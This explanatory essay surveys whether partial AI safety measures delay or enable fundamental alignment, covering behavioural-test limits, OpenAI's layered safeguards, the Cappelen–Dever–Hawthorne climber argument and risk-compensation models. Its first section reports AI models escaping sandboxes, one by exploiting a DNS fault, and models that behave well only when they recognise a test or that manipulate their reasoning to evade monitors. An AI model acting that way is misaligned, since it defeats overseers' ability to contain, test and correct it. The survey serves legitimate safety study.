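# Do partial AI safety mitigations delay or enable fundamental alignment solutions?

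## Partial mitigations and fundamental solutions

AI alignment is research on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned, and misalignment matters more as systems become able to run computer networks or carry out research on their own. The companies that train the most capable models do not have a dependable method of alignment. Meanwhile, they reduce the danger by filtering out dangerous requests, monitoring what their models do, and keeping models off the internet during training.

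Some people who study AI risk think partial mitigations delay the search for a fundamental solution, because a developer that feels safer takes more risks, or because a well-behaved product hides a deeper fault. Others think these mitigations give researchers more time and help them learn things that a solution will need.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence of good aims

Engineers train a modern model by repeatedly adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings so that its output scores better on some measure. They do not write its aims into it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compares studying the resulting system to neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms, but they cannot fully describe what the whole system does.

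Pachocki separates two meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He regards value alignment as the long-term problem, which is difficult because what a model learns in training must generalise to situations that training did not cover. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By Pachocki's account, the models kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people, but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere.

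*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally why more testing may not be enough to catch such gaps. Any test programme covers a finite set of interactions. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about a model's underlying alignment, and P_θ for the probabilities of the test results if θ is true. If two hypotheses θ and θ′ give P_θ = P_θ′, no analysis of the results can separate them, even if they imply quite different behaviour outside the tests. This happens easily when a model's behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with being tested. Good results then show only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave well under test, not all of which are aligned.

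Passing a safety test is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned model might fail it. Suppose a test-aware model misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test, which happens with probability p on each test. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, while an aligned model passes them all, so n clean results multiply the odds in favour of alignment by 1/(1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, 300 clean tests multiply the odds by about 20, but if p is zero, no number of clean tests changes them.

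Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test, and its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only implicitly. This proves that such models can exist and that ordinary training can produce them, but not that commercial models work this way. Santos-Grueiro states explicitly that tests remain useful for finding faults.

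Behavioural tests of alignment are becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour becomes a weaker signal as capability rises, because acting aligned also serves many other aims. The same paper describes the evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal, which seems a fair caution.

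### What developers do instead

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, illustrates the alternative of layering several imperfect protections. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), there are four layers. Alignment training shapes the model's conduct. Isolation restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking relies on classifiers, programs that assess requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for strange behaviour so that staff can step in. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent the damage, limit it or raise an alarm.

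OpenAI changes how much it relies on each of these layers as a model moves from research to release. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. During training, a sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates each job from the computer it runs on, and another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

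An incident in September shows how the layers interact. An OpenAI agent training on a search task got past its isolation by exploiting a fault in the service that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. None of these steps required anyone to know the model's aims, which is the main practical advantage of this kind of protection.

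The next stage is internal deployment, in which employees use the model for real work and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. Before this stage, the company tests the model's alignment and replays records of past work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out an intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering.

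External deployment opens the model to the public, some of whom will try to misuse it. OpenAI adds safety evaluations, outside testing for its most capable models, and after-the-fact investigations that can trace a suspicious user across several accounts. It also reserves some advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities for users it has vetted.

As a model gains more access to the world, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, a layer it does not trust alone during research. A safety review stands between each stage and the next, so much depends on the quality of the reviewers' evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the standard the company would like to reach, which is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration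 and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Monitoring may also get weaker with time. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading chains of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

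### The two definitions and some hard cases

A partial mitigation is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system without establishing that the system is aligned. A safeguard is a partial mitigation placed around a model, such as a misuse filter, monitoring or an isolated training environment. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, uses the narrower term "frontier mitigations" for protective measures on the most advanced models against potential high-severity harms. These include capability limits, behavioural alignment, detection and access control.

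A fundamental solution is a method that gives good grounds to trust an AI system's aims even when the system is more capable than its overseers. This excludes training a perfectly aligned model by luck, with no way of knowing it is aligned, and it excludes methods that work only while people can check the model's answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, similarly distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding or handling it, and he has full-blown superintelligence in mind. In his terms, a permanent ban on superintelligence would presumably avoid the problem.

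Training on human ratings is hard to classify as a partial mitigation or a fundamental solution because its purpose is alignment. People rate a model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This changes the model itself, so it is not a safeguard, but it is still a partial mitigation because raters can reward only what they are able to judge. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, argues that the method breaks down once a model proposes plans that people cannot understand. OpenAI said much the same of its own techniques in 2023. Training on ratings is not a fundamental solution at present, but it could become part of one if researchers found a way for people to judge work beyond their own ability, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

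Interpretability research, in which researchers try to understand a model's internal workings, doesn't fit neatly into either definition. Its findings protect people only when a developer uses them, for example to build a monitor, which is a partial mitigation. But the research might also provide information that behavioural tests cannot. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

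Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can help. MIRI argues that a model has no separate "badness" circuits to find, since the same machinery makes it work and makes it dangerous. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak expects that if a description of a model is simple enough to understand, it will not be accurate enough to rely on. He would still use interpretability as a diagnostic tool, for instance to check which of two training methods produces more deception.

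A pause in training lowers risk while it lasts but gives no information about any model's aims, so it is a partial mitigation. Its effect on a solution depends almost entirely on what people do with the time. MIRI sees no viable quick fixes for a misaligned superintelligence and recommends a worldwide halt until researchers can align one. By the definition above, that halt is also a partial mitigation. So even the sternest critics of present safety work favour one partial mitigation over others, and the disagreement is about which ones help.

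A misuse filter is the easiest of these cases because it deals with the aims of users. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons could work equally well on an aligned model and a misaligned one, so its success is no evidence about alignment. However, misuse and misalignment may not stay so separate. Pachocki expects that an agent with malicious instructions could go further than its operator intended, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

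### Whether there is a solution to delay

These arguments assume that a fundamental solution is something that can arrive early or late. MIRI and Barak have very different ideas of what such a solution would be.

MIRI argues that current methods shape a model's surface behaviour and leave its aims largely to chance. The essay, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. It draws an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced in them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

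MIRI then argues that trial and error will fail at the point where it matters most:

1. Many of the problems of superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems.
2. A system with no real chance of seizing power is in a different situation from one that has such a chance, so its good conduct is poor evidence. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game.
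3. Researchers could therefore test a theory of alignment fully only on a system able to take over, and an error at that stage could be fatal.

MIRI does expect that safe designs exist in principle. It thinks that finding them could take several generations of researchers.

Barak expects AI safety to improve gradually, as aviation safety did, through many layers and a lot of infrastructure rather than a single discovery of this kind. He defines alignment as robust, reasonable compliance. A model should follow its specification exactly where the specification is clear, follow its spirit elsewhere in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable, and keep doing so when an adversary supplies some of its input. This kind of reliability comes in degrees. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and deaths per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly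 a hundredfold. Barak warns that there will be less time than that to make AI safe.

Barak also thinks some of the work cannot wait for a better idea. Discovering a software flaw is of little use if nobody has built a secure way to deliver the fix. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking the integrity of data, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. On this view, partial measures will make up much of the solution. Still, he says that safety will not take care of itself and that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance.

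The main disagreement seems to be about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Barak assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of present ones, so a technique that works now is worth improving and one that shows no promise now is probably not worth pursuing. MIRI rejects this assumption in its first premise.

Several researchers moved towards Barak's view around the start of 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their failures, since no single new model gains a decisive advantage over the world. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from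 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the developer Anthropic, also favours improving safeguards step by step, but he said the work so far had been "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

That leaves MIRI's central claim untested, though it may be tested soon. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that machine intelligence had started to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

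A fundamental solution, as defined here, can be built from many steps. Barak's steps would count if together they gave strong evidence that systems more capable than their overseers comply. For Barak, a delay therefore means reaching the necessary reliability later. MIRI sees the project as taking several generations, so a delay of a few years matters much less to it than whether a measure makes a halt more or less likely.

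### What "delay" and "enable" mean

A partial mitigation delays a fundamental solution if the solution arrives later than it would have without the mitigation. It enables the solution if the solution arrives sooner, or would not have arrived otherwise. Both judgments depend on what would have happened without the mitigation, which nobody can observe.

A delay in this sense can still be worthwhile if it comes with a longer delay to the systems that need the solution. Suppose a pause postpones superhuman systems by six months and slows alignment research by two months because researchers have no new models to study. The solution arrives two months later, but the world gains four months to prepare. A pause could plausibly slow alignment research in this way, since Pachocki observes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with general AI progress, citing training on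 human ratings as one example.

A measure can reduce harm today and still delay a fundamental solution, because limiting what models do and what they can access doesn't determine how soon a solution arrives. That depends on what researchers learn, what developers fund and what governments require.

A safeguard that lowers the yearly risk of disaster can still raise the total risk if it delays a fundamental solution for long enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year until a solution arrives in year 10, which makes the total chance about 18 percent. A safeguard that halves the yearly chance but delays the solution to year 15 lowers the total to 14 percent. If it delays the solution to year 25, the total rises to 22 percent. The break-even point is about year 20. It comes sooner if the yearly risk climbs as models become more capable, which most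 people in this debate expect.

Nobody can measure from the historical record how much partial mitigations delay or hasten a fundamental solution, because there is no comparison world without them and the solution has not arrived. Developers also tend to tighten their measures just after something has gone wrong. OpenAI strengthened its requirements after the Hugging Face intrusion, so if its alignment research were to speed up in 2027, an observer could not easily tell whether the new measures or alarm at the intrusion had caused it. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for clearer evidence may leave society exposed.

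A partial measure might affect a fundamental solution by four main routes, which researchers can study separately. Risk compensation means that developers take more risk because a measure has made their work safer or made it seem safer. Masking means that a measure removes the visible signs of misalignment but leaves some of the misalignment in place. Crowding out means that one measure reduces the money, attention or political support that another receives. A stepping stone is a partial measure that makes a more complete one easier to reach.

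## The argument that safety measures make the first disaster worse

A safeguard could do harm even if it had no effect on alignment research. By preventing small accidents, it may allow developers to go on to build more powerful systems, so that the first serious accident involves a system that can do much more damage. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne formalize this worry in *AI Safety* (2024), which *Philosophical Studies* published in July 2025. They assume that AI threatens human survival and conclude that efforts to make it safer may increase the danger.

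The paper presents the argument as a puzzle in which each step looks reasonable but the conclusion looks absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which step is wrong.

### The climber and the four premises

A rock climber four feet above the ground asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will fall sooner or later. Chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

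This version relies on certainty at every step, which is more than the argument needs. Suppose there are spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, so that a high fall sometimes does less harm than a low one. The onlooker should still refuse if a higher fall is worse on average. Cappelen and colleagues therefore state most of the argument in terms of expectations:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur.
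2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

Together, these premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures. Only the certain-failure premise still requires certainty. A footnote defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so an event like the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would not count. The footnote adds that other definitions would work, but that the choice is delicate.

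The getting-worse premise is stronger than it first appears, because it concerns how bad the world will be overall, not only how much damage the first failure will do. As the paper formulates it, ranking the available actions by the expected damage from the first failure must give the same order as ranking them by expected overall badness. That could be false even if a more damaging first failure is always worse than a less damaging one, because what happens afterward also affects how bad the world will be.

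### Why sterilised instruments are exempt

Cappelen and colleagues do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, using maintenance checklists for aircraft, labelling hospital medicines or locking the front door. Surgeons will always make mistakes, but sterilisation does not make scalpels more dangerous over time. Locking a door does not help burglars develop more powerful methods. The argument does not apply to these measures because its getting-worse and comparison premises are not true of them.

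Aviation is a less clear case. Checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people. The paper accepts this but argues that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. It says the concern would be greater if the industry were heading towards vehicles that carried millions of people. It leaves nuclear safety as an open question, because one nuclear accident might set off others.

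Because of the exemption, the argument can apply to an AI safeguard in some circumstances and not in others. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons resembles sterilisation if the developer would have released the same model without it, but resembles chalk if the developer releases a stronger model because the filter exists. Which case is more common depends on how developers respond to safety work, and that can't be determined from the structure of the argument.

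There is some reason to expect safety measures to help AI become more powerful. A follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, observes that once a system has proved safe, researchers go on to make it more powerful. Training on human ratings is probably the clearest example of a safety technique that helped AI advance. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that it arguably made AI systems reliable enough to sell.

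There is also reason to doubt the comparison premise. In a short discussion of the paper on the forum GreaterWrong, one commenter noted that developers seem to be rushing ahead even where they know of no promising alignment method. If developers would go just as far without safety measures, like a climber who would go just as high without chalk, the premise would be false.

Another commenter complained that the paper overlooks pausing AI training, the central measure that some safety advocates recommend. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, but its argument is quite favorable to pauses. The argument is about measures that let AI capabilities keep growing, whereas a pause holds them at their current level. The paper also lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that its conclusion might support.

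### Optimism and the limits of reliability

The paper considers three replies, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. They have to argue that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait for the next disaster means a more powerful system when it happens. If the possible damage has no upper limit, safety must eventually come arbitrarily close to perfect.

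Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this will happen:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety mechanism depends at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch that cuts the power. There is a realistic limit to how reliable these can become.
- **The perfection barrier.** Each further gain in safety is harder than the one before. A dart player who can hit the board may find the bullseye more than ten times as hard, even if it covers a tenth of the area. Destruction needs no such precision.
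- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** Powerful AI could help with safety, but it would be just as useful for doing harm. Even if the two stay balanced on average, harm will sometimes pull ahead for a while, and the later this first happens, the more damage it does.

Bottlenecking seems right, but it does not make failure certain on every timescale. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to only about 10 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a century. *AI Survival Stories* considers a period of a few thousand years, over which even a tiny annual risk makes failure close to certain. If a fundamental solution is on the way, a partial mitigation has to hold only until that solution arrives. Someone who expects the solution within 20 years can accept everything the paper says about bottlenecks and still deny the premise that failure is certain.

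In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) cite the bottleneck argument but conclude that developers should combine several techniques, since none can be perfectly reliable. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance of failure is still one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

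Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. One is unwillingness to accept worse performance in exchange for safety. Another is a sudden jump in capability that takes a system beyond what a technique can handle. Their analysis is theoretical and covers methods that work mainly through training and design, so it provides little evidence about monitoring or isolation. Still, it suggests that optimists cannot estimate the chance of every technique failing by simply multiplying the small chances that each one fails.

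### Mitigation and the climber's handles

Mitigators accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage, as a net or a mattress would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary efforts of this kind, such as developing an antiviral today if an AI system is going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow. But they doubt that mitigation can keep up with very powerful systems. Cancelling a ripple in a pond takes extremely fine control, even though anyone can make one by throwing a stone. Some harms, such as deaths, also cannot be undone.

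They also argue that mitigation can make matters worse. It may delay the failure, which brings back the original problem. Even if it leaves the average timing unchanged, it may spread the possible times further apart, which increases the average damage when damage rises steeply with power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that damage is the square of a system's power. A failure at power 4 does 16 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely to come at power 2 or power 6 has the same average power but does 20 units of damage on average, because failing at power 6 adds 20 units and failing at power 2 saves only 12.

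The paper seems to understate the importance of its next concession. Suppose someone fixes handles to the cliff. The handles make climbing easier, so the climber gets higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. Her expected fall may then be from higher up and still do less harm, in which case the getting-worse premise fails.

Many real safeguards limit the damage when a system fails. An isolated training environment makes an escape less likely and also restricts what an escaped model can reach. A system that can halt a model's output within seconds is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. If damage equals the square of power, a safeguard that lets a system reach twice the power before it fails still reduces the harm, provided it cuts the damage at each level of power by more than three quarters. It is doubtful that any existing safeguard would do that well against a much more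 capable model, because of bottlenecking.

### Holism and the second climb

Holists agree that safety measures may make the first failure worse, but think it is a mistake to judge a policy by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as an attack on the comparison premise. It seems better classified as an attack on the getting-worse premise, since a holist can accept that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.

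In the paper's own example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly.

The authors reply that AI differs from this example because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen. They say the calculation becomes "more delicate" if the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that preventing early accidents could make the final disaster come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so develops faster.

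A second kind of holist argues that the benefits of AI will outweigh even a terrible final outcome. The paper calls this too speculative to rely on, because for every benefit that powerful AI might bring, such as a cure for cancer, one can name a matching harm, such as a new virus.

A third kind of objection is that people learn from failure. In the version Cappelen and colleagues consider, a serious first failure teaches more than a mild one, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. They answer that their argument applies to each climb separately. If chalk makes the first climb worse, it makes the second worse too, so the case against chalk gets stronger over many climbs. They also doubt that institutions would apply the lessons quickly enough.

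This answer is incomplete because AI development, unlike a climber who falls, would not start again from the ground after a disaster. Developers would still have their chips, their methods and in most cases their models, and if they carried on, the next failure would involve a system at least as powerful as the last. A policy that allows an early failure may therefore lead to both that failure and a later, larger one.

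The paper comes close to discussing this issue in a footnote about an especially hopeful holist, who thinks a severe first failure would end all climbing forever but a mild one would not. The authors call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no "knock down argument" against it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Damage is again the square of a system's power. Without a safety measure, the first failure comes at power 3 and causes damage of 9. With the measure, developers get past that point safely and reach power 6, where a failure occurs with probability q and causes damage of 36, so the expected damage is 36q.

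If the first failure ends the climb, the measure is worth having only when the expected damage with it, 36q, is less than the 9 expected without it, so q must be below 25 percent. At q = 0.2, the measure reduces the expected damage from 9 to 7.2. At q = 1, as the certain-failure premise requires, it quadruples the damage. The argument therefore depends on the certain-failure premise, even though that premise looks the most like a simplification.

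Few people who have put numbers on AI disaster treat it as certain. *AI Survival Stories* calculates the chance that AI destroys humanity by multiplying together the chances that four routes to survival fail. Its illustrative results are 0.01 percent for a strong optimist, 6 percent for a moderate one, 22 percent for someone who puts most hope in alignment, 48 percent for someone who puts most hope in a ban, and 66 percent for a pessimist. These figures are compatible with the certain-failure premise, because an event that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than the end of humanity. But if the failure at power 6 stands for the end of humanity, these are the relevant figures, and three of them are below 25 percent while two are above it.

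Now suppose that developers who go without the measure suffer the first failure at power 3 and then, with probability c, continue to a second failure at power 6. The expected harm without the measure is then 9 + 36c. The measure is better when 36q is less than 9 + 36c, that is, when c is greater than q − 0.25.

| Chance of failure at power 6 with the measure (q) | Expected cost with the measure | The measure is better if c is above |
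|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 25.2 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 36 | 0.75 |

At q = 0.7, for example, the measure is better if the chance of a second failure is above 45 percent. If the early failure changes nothing, c should be at least as high as q, and the measure is better in every row. Extending both histories to include still larger failures doesn't change the comparison, as long as the same ones occur in both.

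The certain-failure premise now works against the argument. If continued development always ends in a large failure, then c is 1 unless the early failure stops or redirects development. With c at 1, total harm would be 45 without the measure and 36 with it. The argument therefore depends on early failures changing behaviour, which is not one of its four premises.

Suppose the early failure does harm d and the later one does harm D. Going without the measure is better only when the early failure lowers the chance of the later one by more than d/D. Here that is 9/36, or 25 percentage points. If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the later one kills everybody, the required reduction is only about one in 800,000.

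This low bar is a large part of why the argument is persuasive, because a disaster on that scale seems quite likely to have some effect on AI policy. It also makes the argument fragile, because the conclusion then depends almost entirely on whether early failures make later ones more or less likely, and the effect could go either way.

### Whether early failures act as warnings

A warning failure is a failure small enough to survive and visible enough to change what developers or governments do. *AI Survival Stories* describes a hypothetical case where a safeguard prevents one. An AI system becomes capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes in AI development. Some years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

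The authors think safety research has a hidden downside that few people consider. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing a particular accident removes its direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. Instead, they recommend working out in advance how to turn an accident into policy. They add that anyone who takes this route seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, since licensing is more likely to prevent the accident.

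A large accident would be likely to lead to a ban but is unlikely to happen, and the small accidents that are likely to happen probably wouldn't lead to one. To lead to a ban, an accident must also be clearly the fault of an AI system and must not seem fixable with a small adjustment. The last condition is hard to meet. Sterri and Skjelbred expect companies that profit from AI to describe a fatal malfunction as a technical glitch.

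The record outside AI is mixed. *AI Survival Stories* credits the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and have kept getting bigger. The paper also notes that none of its successful examples has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

Repeated small failures can have the opposite effect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to treat a survived failure as evidence of safety. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets for years before Challenger broke up in 1986. Each flight that returned made the next one easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. In terms of the worked example, each of these small failures probably raised c.

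The Boeing 737 MAX is a more troubling case because its first failure was large and public. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 after faulty sensor data led the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster and that investigators had documented well. They acknowledge that such cases can explain how organisations drift into failure but not how often they do.

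Competition might blunt a warning even among developers who understand it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy a powerful system. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that deployment goes safely, I the cost of deploying, D the damage each developer suffers in a catastrophe, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Each developer is willing to deploy once leading is worth as much as following. The catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, so deployment begins when

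V = I / (π(1 − 2S)).

D does not appear in this formula, so a warning that convinces both developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought does not make either of them wait. Tan concludes that a warning shot would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit or requiring the winner to share the prize. A warning could even speed up the race if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's.

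The result depends on two strong assumptions, that a developer that waits faces the same catastrophe from its rival and that coming second is worth almost nothing. If the runner-up keeps a large enough share of the prize, developers again weigh the risk of catastrophe for themselves. In the formula, a failure that lowers both developers' estimates of π raises the threshold, and halving π doubles it. An accident that shows a safety method is unreliable may therefore slow a race more than one that shows only how bad a catastrophe would be.

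There may also be no warning at all, which Sterri and Skjelbred consider the biggest problem with relying on accidents. A misaligned system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, and its first visible failure would then come too late to learn from. In that case, withholding safeguards would allow ordinary accidents to happen without exposing the most important danger.

Sterri and Skjelbred also object on ethical grounds. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they support using accidents, not causing them or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. This is a reasonable defence of the follow-up paper, but it does not help the original argument, which recommends withholding safety measures. People can prepare to make good use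 of an accident while trying hard to prevent it. Trying to prevent it may even help, since Sterri and Skjelbred think that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would struggle to use it convincingly.

Rory Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that the follow-up fails to establish that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Its authors reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons for thinking success less likely. Svarc's criticism does not refute the certain-failure premise, because an AI system could cause 10,000 deaths by accident, without any conflict. But it is relevant to how large D is and how likely the later disaster is, and therefore to how much anyone should sacrifice for a warning.

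A safeguard can prevent an accident and still preserve the warning. *AI Survival Stories* itself allows that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban. In the story of the city, the technology that stops the system presumably also records what the system tried to do. If the developer publishes that record, governments get much of the evidence that the destruction of the city would have given them. Sterri and Skjelbred add that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent major ones, which would lower q. The argument is much stronger against safeguards that block dangerous behaviour quietly than against those that also require the developer to report it.

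## Risk compensation among AI developers

The climber argument applies to AI only if developers respond to safety work by building or releasing more dangerous systems. The standard example of such risk compensation is from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

The economist Philip Trammell models the same response in an AI developer in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). He aims to show what the effect depends on and does not claim to know how large it is in AI. He starts with a single developer that judges the risk correctly and would suffer the whole loss itself.

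### How far one developer goes

People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or proves safe, and the chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S).

Survival is certain if the developer builds nothing, and it becomes less likely as C rises. More safety work slows that decline.

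A catastrophe gives the developer a utility of 0. Survival gives it C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI system is than catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises exp(−C/S) × (C + k). Raising C slightly increases the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the first at a rate of 1/S. Going further pays until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S, so the developer chooses

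C = S − k.

If S is below k, even the first increase in C does the developer more harm than good, so the developer chooses C = 0. Once S is above k, the chance of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

Suppose k is 1. At S = 1, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance is 47 percent. If it had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the chance would have risen by 17 percentage points to 78 percent. The extra capability cancels that gain and takes away another 14 points, so the offset is about 180 percent.

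Trammell explains this result in terms of prices. Doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk, which is like a fall in the price of capability. He compares safety work to government funding for better carrot farming. People will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes, depending on how readily they substitute one for the other. In this analogy, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival.

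Whether survival rises or falls with S depends on k. If k is 0, the developer has nothing to protect except the prize itself, so it uses the whole safety gain to increase capability, and survival stays at 37 percent whatever S is. If k is positive, the developer holds back at low S to protect what it already has, but that concern matters less as the prize grows, so survival falls as S rises. Survival rises with S only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer considers life without AI worse than catastrophe.

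The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected utility rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2 at S = 2 and 1.9 at S = 4, because it accepts more risk for a larger prize. Someone who shared its values would welcome the safety work, but the result is bad for people who care mainly about survival or who would get little of the prize.

The direction of the effect does not depend on the exponential formula. If survival is instead 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the chance of survival is two-thirds at every level of S. Trammell's claim that his results also hold for S/(C + S) seems too strong, because with that formula the developer's utility keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so there is no best finite choice. Once S passed k, a developer would go from building nothing to building as much as it could. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how risk grows with capability,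 which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

### What a ceiling on capability changes

Aviation does not fit this simple version. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Making aeroplanes safe enough to use therefore led to more accidents, but further safety work then greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Trammell attributes the later improvement to the limited benefits of recklessness. Even if safety were no concern, flying as fast and carelessly as possible would save passengers only a little time and money.

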